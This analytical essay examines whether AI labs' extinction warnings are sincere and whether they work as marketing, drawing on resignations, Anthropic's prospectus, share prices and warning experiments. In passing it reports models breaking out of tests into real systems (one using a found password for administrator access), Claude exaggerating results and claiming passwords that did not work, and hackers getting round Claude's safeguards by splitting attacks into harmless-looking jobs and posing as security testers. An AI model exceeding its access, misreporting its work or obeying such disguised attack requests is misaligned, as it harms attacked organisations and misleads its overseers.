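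Bengio stands to gain from their resignations. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and that month Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work. He writes in his letter that LawZero and groups like it lack "time, and people like you".

One objection is that if the worried staff leave, less worried people will build the systems. If a lab can hire a replacement who is nearly as good, safety suffers little and LawZero gains a researcher. Otherwise, the lab may lose the person most likely to notice that something is wrong.

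Bengio's complaint about conduct also strengthens the complaint about wording. People who hear an executive warn of catastrophe and then see an ordinary product launch may reasonably conclude that the executive didn't mean it, even if the warning was plainly worded.

### Too frightening and too mild

These criticisms are hard to reconcile with the charge that the warnings are marketing. Paris Marx argues that the labs use tales of disaster to impress investors, yet Anthropic's critics complain that its chief executive plays down human extinction by calling it an autonomy risk. The January essay drew both complaints. Quartz described it as "urgent, sweeping, and delivered from a podium built out of venture capital", while Mowshowitz thought it told people not to take the danger too seriously.

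Each reaction makes sense for its audience. Mowshowitz already knew the arguments and compared the essay with his own belief that AI development on its present path will probably kill everyone. A business journalist would be more likely to compare it with what other chief executives publish.

A company can also vary its wording to suit its audience. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that securities law requires a warning to share buyers, while "nobody asked the rest of us". But even share buyers got two versions of the warning in the same prospectus. According to Ortutay, the founders' letter says that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good". The founders were trying to attract investors and chose the milder sentence, leaving the existential risks to the section that protects the company from lawsuits. This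 difference in wording fits the argument from omission better than it fits Marx's.

The same sentence can both understate the danger and market the product. If a lab softens a warning of extinction to "AI will be enormously powerful and will bring challenges", it still boasts of AI's power but barely admits that its makers may lose control. Bensinger accuses Anthropic of something similar, saying it has put far more effort into telling people how powerful AI is than into alerting them to the hazards. Serazio could accept that description too, because he claims only that such talk promotes the product.

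In November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the signatories also included Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, and Beff Jezos, a prominent figure in a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. People could sign that statement whether they think Anthropic exaggerates the danger or hides it.

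## Do the people giving the warnings believe them?

Some critics say Anthropic exaggerates the danger and others say it hides the danger, but both groups suspect that the company doesn't say what it thinks. Its public statements can't settle this, because an executive could give the same interviews whether or not they believed the warnings. Costly signals are more useful evidence. These are acts that support a claim because someone who didn't believe it would have little reason to accept the losses they bring.

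In a hypothetical group of 200 people who work in AI, half believe that it could kill everyone, and the other half are pretenders who would say so only because it suits them. A public warning requires no sacrifice, so 90 of the believers and 80 of the pretenders issue one. Hearing someone give a warning therefore raises the probability that they believe it from 50% to about 53% (90 of 170). If 30 of the believers give up a fortune over the danger, and three of the pretenders do the same, perhaps because they want to be famous, the probability that someone who makes this sacrifice believes the warning is about 91% (30 of 33).

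The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how many pretenders there are. In this example, keeping the fortune is also weak evidence against belief. Seventy believers and 97 pretenders keep theirs, so learning that someone kept a fortune lowers the probability that they are a believer only to about 42%.

### Coxon leaves before the shares vest

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He was 27 and had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt, and giving up his job is stronger evidence that he believed this than the statement itself.

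Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before they own any of their shares outright. Coxon left after four, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), while the company was preparing a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he was leaving the industry. Someone who didn't believe the warnings would surely have waited two more months to get the shares and then said the same things.

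Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, so in theory he could profit if customers left Anthropic for its rival. But he attacked both companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which would be unlikely to help its share price. He also wanted attention, since he timed his post to coincide with an exclusive in the Wall Street Journal, though a sincere person with an urgent warning would want it too.

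Other insiders had left with similar warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon with Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Axios points out that people who resigned earlier, particularly from Google, had worked for years and had presumably collected their shares, so Coxon's departure is better evidence of sincerity.

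It is a signal of what Coxon believes, but he also described his colleagues' views. In the thread, which Marcus reproduces, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he heard the same people express fear. If that is right, they say less in public than they believe, the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing. This evidence is second-hand, but Coxon made a sacrifice to give it. He also passed up an easy chance to exaggerate when he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he worried about what the pressure would do later.

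### Hubinger's reply, a blunder or an advertisement

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. He replied to Coxon's thread that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

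Nairobi Law Monthly reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but worried that the technology might soon start to improve itself.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that people widely took the post as either a disastrous gaffe or "a calculated dose of fear marketing" just before the share sale. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* treats it as a blunder and advises public relations departments that a company can manage a critic who leaves, but that colleagues who publicly agree with the critic may be a bigger problem. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* says the post might complicate the share sale.

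Critics who call the post a blunder concede that Hubinger meant it. If it was marketing, they would need to explain why he mentioned the missing plan, which is unlikely to attract customers. His remark about current models fits both sincerity and marketing, because it makes Claude sound less impressive but also reassures paying customers.

His post was weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's resignation, since he kept his job. Still, few employees would say publicly, weeks before their company sells shares, that it doesn't know how to solve its most important problem. His colleague Samuel Marks supported him, writing that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" and that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down".

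### What the prospectus admits

After Coxon resigned, the investor and researcher Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk "better appear on their S-1". SiliconANGLE quotes him calling this "the best test" of whether the company seriously believed in the risk. The State of AI similarly argues that for five years Anthropic could talk about existential risk as part of its brand with little consequence, whereas it is legally liable for what it tells investors.

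Anthropic published the filing on 26 October. In the key sentence, which DMNews prints in full, the company writes that "[c]oncerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

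Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger. The passive voice lets Anthropic avoid saying who is worried. The filing's statement would be true even if Amodei thought the concerns were nonsense, as long as someone at the company had raised them, and everyone knew after Hubinger's post that someone had.

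Other passages are more specific. Nolan reports the warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and accessed somebody's personal information. Victims and investigators could contradict Anthropic if it got such details wrong. But the details are evidence of what the models did, and a company could disclose them all without expecting anyone to die.

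Much of the coverage focused on the length of the risk section, which at 69,800 words was more than four times as long as Meta's. Mills also reports that the filing from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had 50,400 words of risks. Nobody suggests that Quantinuum fears its computers could cause human extinction, so the length of a risk section probably reflects legal caution more than fear of catastrophe. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, similarly told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

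Disclosing a risk protects a company from lawsuits and adding a paragraph takes little effort, so a company that privately dismissed the idea of extinction would include the warning too. If 98% of companies that believe the warning and 90% of those that only pretend to would include it, finding it raises the probability of belief from 50% to about 52%, while finding it missing would lower the probability to about 17%. Azhar's test could therefore have produced strong evidence that Anthropic didn't believe the warning, but only weak evidence that it did.

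The legal purpose also shapes which risks the warnings cover. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone other than investors. Ortutay quotes a typical passage about models developing too fast for adequate safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business".

### Before the companies, and in private

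Alexander argues that the heads of the labs gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in AI. Early warnings are better evidence of sincerity than recent ones because there was no product to advertise. Altman's 2015 blog post about superhuman machines is the clearest case, though he co-founded OpenAI that December. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI safety in 2016, but it dealt with accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, so it is better evidence of a long-standing interest in safety than of a fear of extinction.

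Private messages should be more revealing, because the writer has no public to impress, though they can still be written to persuade the recipient. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, shows that Altman was using the labs' main argument for building AI before he had a lab to defend. But Musk was rich, already afraid of AI and soon to help fund OpenAI, and his lawsuit accused Altman of preying on that fear.

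Staff have voiced similar fears to reporters for years. When the journalist Kevin Roose visited Anthropic in 2023, "dread was a dominant theme" of the conversations. In a passage that Willison quotes, he compared himself to a food writer at a trendy restaurant whose kitchen staff wanted to talk only about food poisoning. In September 2026, Curi, Mills and Fried wrote in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that the dozens of people they had been talking with for months inside Anthropic and OpenAI sounded "increasingly spooked".

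Dozens of people at two rival companies would struggle to keep up a pretence for years without anyone giving it away, especially since information often leaks from the labs. Still, people talking to reporters know they have an audience, which may affect what they say. The memo from OpenAI's chief revenue officer expresses faith in a positive message, which suggests that OpenAI's sales team was not trying to sell by frightening people.

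DMNews quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, accusing Anthropic's leaders of warning in public about AI that improves itself while privately boasting to prospective investors that their work on it is a "competitive advantage". The warnings and the boasts could both be sincere, since a person can think that a technology is dangerous and also that being first to build it will make a lot of money.

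### Pausing and carrying on

OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training after their models broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, and both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Because pausing delays a lab's work, these pauses suggest that the labs worry about such incidents. They don't show that the labs worry about extinction, since any company whose software has just attacked a stranger's computers has at least legal reasons to stop and investigate.

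They also didn't last. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. Reece mentions that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 over safety, which looks more costly, although a company might also welcome a safety reason for dropping a disappointing model. Anthropic also lost sales by restricting the release of Mythos, but that decision was about cyberattacks.

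The labs kept building while they gave these warnings. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes a fortnight in June in which both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport argues that people who believed these warnings would stop. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next step and carries it out. He considers most such agents harmless and worries about the ones with hacking tools, few safety checks and permission to run unsupervised for days. He says the labs could give these up with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue".

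Newport is probably wrong about the revenue. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, stopping would be ruinous, and money can help explain why the labs don't. If Newport is right, the marketing objection is hard to defend, because greed can't explain why they persist. He guesses that their leaders hold an ideology of technological salvation and see themselves as prophets of a new age. He therefore accepts that they are sincere, and finds this more alarming than a lie.

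Continuing to build AI, like keeping a fortune, is weak evidence that someone's warnings are insincere, because people can act against their beliefs. A doctor who smokes may still believe the research on lung cancer. Many lab employees also think a worse company would take their company's place, which gives even a frightened person a reason to stay. Their behaviour does count against the idea that they think disaster is nearly certain, since someone who put the chance at 95% would have little reason to want their own company to build the technology first.

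### Staff, executives and companies

The evidence that people believe their own warnings is strongest for Anthropic's research staff. Coxon gave up shares, Hubinger and Marks embarrassed their employer, and none of them had to speak. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, where Coxon found less concern.

Anthropic also tries to hire people who care about more than money. It has asked applicants how they would feel if its stock went to zero, according to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). One applicant wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy and the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Applicants can fake the right answer, but such questions probably do bring in more people who believe the warnings. That also makes agreement among the staff weaker evidence that the warnings are true.

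Executives have given up less and stand to gain more. The best evidence that they believe the warnings is indirect. They have said similar things for years, and subordinates report that they are more frightened in private. This makes it likely that Amodei means what he says and somewhat likely that Altman does, but it doesn't show how much the belief affects their decisions. Amodei can't blame shareholders alone if he decides to hurry, because Anthropic's filing gives its seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders.

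A company doesn't have beliefs in the way its staff do, so the nearest thing to examine is its commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it must have before it trains or releases more capable models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". But the original text only implied that the company would pause if it fell short, and allowed it to loosen its commitments if other developers didn't match them. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades the labs' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026, The Next Web reports, Anthropic abandoned a commitment that it had made regardless of what its rivals did.

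*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses that every step "happened at a higher valuation". This is weak evidence, since Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that almost anything it did happened at a higher one. The direction of the changes is more telling. In November, as trading in Anthropic's shares began, Amodei promised to pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Mowshowitz had already concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. Whatever its staff believe, the company has mostly kept its freedom to act against those beliefs.

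### Sincere and badly founded

In 1844 thousands of Americans expected Christ to return on October 22. Some left their crops to rot in the fields, a large sacrifice for a belief that turned out to be wrong. A sacrifice is evidence that someone believes a claim, but it adds little evidence that the claim is true.

Lab researchers have more evidence than the farmers did, because they have watched AI agents break out of tests, but they have no way to check their estimates. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on 100 days can count how many were wet, while Hubinger can't do the same for extinction. The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the figure far lower than he does, and some at effectively zero. Axios says that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, an equally uncertain colleague might just as well have said 2% or 30%.

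Marcus accepts that the staff are sincere but doubts that they have the right expertise. He sees little reason to think they know much "about how the world works beyond their technical expertise", and says he has never seen any of them explain convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last person.

Suppose a researcher sincerely believes there is a 50% chance that AI becomes capable enough to kill everyone, a 50% chance that it then turns hostile, and a 40% chance that it then succeeds. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. The researcher's work bears mostly on the first two numbers. If a military historian just as sincerely put the third at 4%, the total would fall to 1%.

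Some well-informed outsiders find the labs' figures plausible. Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Christiano had long expected AI to advance gradually and turn out safe, but as he joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team he said he now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of it very soon. Neither is an expert on war, but the historian's 4% would also be a guess, because nobody has ever fought an opponent much cleverer than people.

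## Do the warnings bring in customers and investors?

A lab can believe its own warning and still make money from it. The marketing objection depends on the claim that warnings help to sell something. It is right about the money only if fewer companies would have wanted Anthropic's model, or investors would have valued Anthropic less or offered it worse terms, had the company announced the same model with the same abilities but left out the danger.

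Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic's warnings, so people compare what happened before a warning with what happened after it. This can mislead, because something else may have caused the change. An ice-cream seller who puts up a sign about tooth decay in May will sell more in July because of the heat, not the sign. The evidence also has to be considered separately for business buyers, investors, governments and consumers, because they want different things from a lab.

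### Banks that asked for Mythos

The best evidence for the objection comes from business buyers in April 2026. Anthropic first released Mythos to 40 companies, and JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them, according to S&P Global. Other financial companies soon wanted it. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) names three large Indian firms, One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs, and quotes someone who had "an urgent call with Anthropic". Anthropic said that same week that it would bring the model to British financial institutions within days, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

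The Indian firms' rush to contact Anthropic was unusual for a product launch, but they wanted Mythos to find holes in their own systems, and they would have wanted a good tool for that job even if Anthropic had called it a security scanner and said nothing else. The warning probably added urgency, since it implied that criminals might soon have something similar. Knowing that JPMorgan already had the model probably did too. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union were also discussing Mythos with bank bosses, and a bank whose regulator asks about a model has a reason to get it. All of this happened within a few weeks, so it's impossible to tell from the requests how much of the demand came from the warning.

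Requests for access are not sales either. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a successful attack on the code of any partner in its restricted release could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimates, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Some are nonprofits that maintain software other organisations rely on. Nonprofits are an unlikely first choice for a company seeking sales, although organisations this important often have large budgets.

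Surveys that ask buyers why they chose a supplier would be of limited help in showing whether the warnings influenced them. A head of security who buys Claude after reading that it can break into banks will probably cite "performance", because fear is hard to justify to the finance department. That answer may even be honest, since they learned about the performance from the warning.

### What security shares did

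Share prices show how people invest their own money. Anthropic had no public shares until November 2026, so the earlier evidence comes from the share prices of security companies whose business its models might help or destroy.

In February Anthropic launched a code scanner that finds software flaws and suggests fixes. The following Monday, shares in CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell nearly 10% and Palo Alto Networks fell 3%, according to B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026). News of Anthropic's Mythos model leaked on 27 March, and that day CrowdStrike and Palo Alto fell 5% and Zscaler fell 6%, according to Kumaresan's *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (2026). When Anthropic announced the model in April and named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto as partners, both companies' shares jumped. Stocktwits' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge* says CrowdStrike had its best day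 in more than six months. Yet CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* described another fall in the sector as surprising, given how many big companies were taking part in the collaboration.

The February scanner is a useful comparison because it was an ordinary product launch. CrowdStrike and Zscaler fell further after it than after the leak about a model with alarming capabilities, though Palo Alto fell less. Traders seem to have been considering whether Anthropic's tools would replace the security firms' products, which they could do with or without a warning. The April jump is also hard to attribute to fear, because being named as a partner was good news in itself. A proper study would at least subtract the whole market's movement on each day.

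Over a longer period, the warning may have raised cybersecurity companies' share prices. *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector*, a June 2026 news report, says that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto shares each rose more than 70% between April and the end of May, and attributes the rise to Mythos. Both stocks had fallen earlier in the year, so part of the rise was a recovery, and an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies thought people "probably got a little over their skis". If the warning did cause the rise, it mainly benefited shareholders in companies other than the one that issued it.

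### Why investors can ignore extinction

Anthropic's shares began trading only a few weeks ago at $83 and fell into the $70s during a wider sell-off triggered by a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. Rumours then spread that Anthropic was about to announce a discovery about encryption, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. On 30 November the shares reached $107, up 36% in five days. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, suspects that the publicity alone was enough to raise the price.

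Fear may explain this first rise, but the shares also rose after official reassurance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that the price hit a new high of $123.18 three days later, as investors considered a statement from American agencies that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption now in use. Both the frightening rumour and the reassurance implied that Anthropic's models could do remarkable mathematics, so admiration for the models would explain both rises. One week of trading is weak evidence, however.

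The risk of extinction hardly seems to trouble investors. Two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, described the prospect of an AI apocalypse as "surprisingly bullish". Suppose an investor accepts a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and is choosing between shares in Anthropic and shares in a supermarket chain. If everyone dies, both are worthless, so the choice depends entirely on the other 90%, in which a company with such a powerful product may do very well. The investor can therefore believe the whole warning but act only on what it implies about the product's power.

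Smaller AI disasters would hurt Anthropic but not a supermarket. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, treats rogue AI as an ordinary operational risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower launches and a loss of customers' trust. Rolfes calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, but when asked what would justify a $2 trillion valuation, he talks about lasting revenue, loyal users and a profit margin that has to rise from about 44% to 70%. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes Tomasz Tunguz of Theory Ventures, who likewise mentions growth, margins and computing bills when discussing the case for and against the shares.

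Some investors may even pay less for a cautious company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that they might discount Anthropic's stock because its legal form obliges it to weigh humanity's interests against theirs. A warning can also cost other companies money. In September 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* considered whether Amodei's call for restraint would hurt chipmakers, which sell less if the labs slow down.

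OpenAI's case is hard to reconcile with the claim that the September warnings were meant to sell shares. Altman was also issuing warnings, but he called a stock market debut "ill-advised", according to Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. Anthropic went ahead with its own debut.

### Anthropic's revenue in a year of warnings

Critics most naturally point to Anthropic's growth, but its timing alone doesn't show that the warnings caused it. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that the company's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, reached $47 billion, up from $10 billion the year before. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. The Mythos warning came between those valuations, but so did the Pentagon's blacklisting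 of the company at the end of February.

Claude's usefulness, especially for writing software, is a simpler explanation. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the prospectus that enterprise-plan users who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. At that rate, a customer would need more than 1,100 such users to spend $1 million a year. Nearly 2,000 customers pay at least that much, according to Fried, and about 250 pay $10 million or more. Most of the big bills probably come from programmers and from companies that build Claude into their own products. These buyers can measure what they get by checking whether the code works.

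Fried also reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts think many of them were copying Claude's answers in bulk to train rival models. Those customers probably thought highly of Claude, but warnings about extinction are unlikely to have attracted them.

The third quarter is a rough test of whether warnings sell Claude, because it included the July letter from lab employees, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's warning about swarms of agents. If they do, Anthropic should have had a very strong quarter. Its revenue grew 45% to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz calls disappointing by the company's standards. He attributes this to the models, because users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's Fable had problems over data retention. Business may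 also be slower in summer.

The slow quarter doesn't refute the marketing objection, since Coxon resigned only three weeks before the quarter ended and large companies can take months to sign a contract. Growth might also have been even slower without the warnings. But anyone who credits the warnings for the growth in spring has to explain why it slowed in summer, and the quality of the models explains both.

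### What the warnings cost in Washington

The government is a customer as well as a regulator, and Anthropic has lost business with it. In February President Trump announced that he had told every federal agency to drop Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the fight could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

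This resulted from a dispute over permitted uses, not from the warnings. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company could have accepted those terms, or refused them and been punished in the same way, whether or not it had warned of extinction.

In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. The ruling suggests that Anthropic's public statements worsened the dispute, though its statements about the Pentagon's demands may have mattered more than any about catastrophe. In September, however, the judges who heard the appeal split over the "supply-chain risk" label and let it stand. Anthropic now wants all of the appeal court's judges to consider the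 case again.

Other political problems are more closely connected to what Anthropic says. In its prospectus, the company attributes criticism from powerful politicians to its "public positions, stated values, policy advocacy, or statements by our executives". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company fears investigations, selective enforcement of the rules, and worse treatment over government contracts and visas for its staff. Trump mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". David Sacks made his 2025 accusation of fear-mongering in response to Jack Clark's essay about being afraid, so in that case a warning clearly provoked hostility.

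These are mostly harms that Anthropic might suffer, and prospectuses routinely list even unlikely risks. Still, *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* (Bonifacic, 2026) argues that the company is right to worry about its regulatory future. Anthropic told investors that it expects to keep speaking out. It might do so because it believes what it says or because it thinks the benefits outweigh the harms.

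Warnings also encourage regulation, which can be expensive even for a company that asks for it. Anthropic took in roughly $180 million a day in the third quarter. If a new model would raise sales by 10% and a compulsory test held it back for 30 days, the delay would cost the company about $550 million in sales. Rivals would face the same delay, which would reduce the loss.

### Cigarettes, sweetener and hair loss

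The existing experiments on warnings studied consumers, though the products were not AI. The most relevant are in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013). The researchers suspected that a warning makes the product less attractive but the advertisement more trustworthy, because the seller seems to be giving both sides. They predicted that over time people would forget the details of the side effects and keep the general impression of honesty.

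In the first of their four studies, 71 smokers in Israel saw an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes. Half saw a version with a health warning. Everyone could then order packs at $2 each, for delivery either within 24 hours or in three months. In the second, 74 women saw an advertisement for an artificial sweetener and could order it either immediately or two weeks later. A further study asked 76 men to rate a hair-loss drug that could cause weight gain. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, and these were the averages:

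| Product and measure | Timing | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, packs ordered | Delivery within 24 hours | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Cigarettes, packs ordered | Delivery in three months | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener, packages ordered | Immediately | 5.50 | 0.33 |
| Sweetener, packages ordered | Two weeks later | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| Hair-loss drug, appeal out of 7 | Immediately | 4.29 | 3.17 |
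| Hair-loss drug, appeal out of 7 | Two weeks later | 3.35 | 4.94 |

All three times, the warning put people off at first and attracted them later. In the hair-loss study, trust followed the predicted pattern, with men who judged the advertisement immediately trusting it about equally with or without the warning. After two weeks, trust was 4.88 out of 7 with the warning and 3.35 without it. In the remaining study, 34 men saw an advertisement for an erectile-dysfunction drug, always with a warning. Those who thought the drug would come out the following year found it more attractive and worried less about side effects than those who expected it soon.

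Most of the groups had fewer than 20 people. Orders varied so much that a few keen smokers could have produced much of the average of 5.16 packs, and several of the key comparisons only just reached statistical significance. The results are some evidence for the direction of the effects, but the sizes are very uncertain.

The results apply only partly to AI. Companies often buy software weeks or months after they first hear about it, so the delay is realistic. But weight gain is an unwanted side effect of a baldness treatment, whereas a bank wants Mythos for the ability that makes it dangerous. A bank also has lawyers and security staff who will reread the warning before anyone signs. AI labs give their warnings voluntarily, though many people don't believe that. Steinhart and colleagues tried to test whether voluntary warnings work differently from compulsory ones, but most participants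 refused to believe that any seller would warn them voluntarily.

If the effect exists for AI, a warning would help sell Claude by making Anthropic seem honest, not by making Claude seem powerful, as most critics say. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, which fits Serazio's version of the objection.

### An experiment on buyers

In real announcements, companies claim that a model is capable and that it is dangerous at the same time, so the effects of the two claims are hard to tell apart. An experiment could separate them. Researchers would recruit people who buy software for companies and show them a launch announcement from an invented lab, so that opinions about Anthropic didn't affect the answers. Everyone would read that the model finds unknown flaws in banking software. A random half would also read that criminals could use it to break into banks and that the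 lab couldn't guarantee its safeguards would stop them.

The buyers would then divide a fixed budget among this model and two competitors, and say whether they wanted a trial. Some would decide immediately and others six weeks later, to test for the delayed effect that Steinhart and colleagues found. If the danger claim raised demand, the marketing objection would have its first solid support among business buyers. If it lowered demand or made no difference, critics would have to show that companies profit from the warnings in some other way. Further groups could read about extinction instead of bank robbery, since a warning that helps sell security tools may not help sell an office assistant. Professional investors could value the same invented lab from two versions of a prospectus.

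The study would have to be much bigger than the one on cigarettes. If 20% of buyers who don't see the danger claim ask for a trial, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 30%, and about 1,100 to detect a rise to 25%. A university would find it hard to recruit that many executives. Anthropic could do it easily, because it has 11,900 customers who each spend more than $100,000, according to Rijo. But it would have an interest in the result, so it should publish the plan before it starts and let outsiders analyse the data.

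## Were the labs' warnings about cyberattacks accurate?

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction yet, but claims about hacking can be checked within months, using evidence from the victims of break-ins and the fixes for software flaws. Anthropic made two of the most prominent such claims, about an espionage campaign in 2025 and about its model Mythos in 2026, and enough time has passed to check both.

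### The espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts on about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a "handful" of successful break-ins. The company believed this was the first documented case of AI carrying out a large cyberattack mostly by itself.

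The hackers wrote a program that split each attack into small jobs, such as mapping a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and handed them to copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the hackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per attack, such as whether to go ahead with a break-in. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

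Security researchers complained mostly about what Anthropic had left out. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators of a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Typical examples are web addresses and digital fingerprints of files. Anthropic published none, and it didn't name any of the ready-made hacking tools Claude had used. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, one researcher asked how a response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent on its network. Publishing indicators was possible, since the security firm Volexity had done so a month earlier for another group that it believed was using language models.

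Researchers also had an older reason to doubt the labs' claims. In 2024 Anthropic's security chief said, giving an example, that a Claude model could find complex software flaws with trivial prompts. The researcher Sean Heelan checked the example and found that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and its fix.

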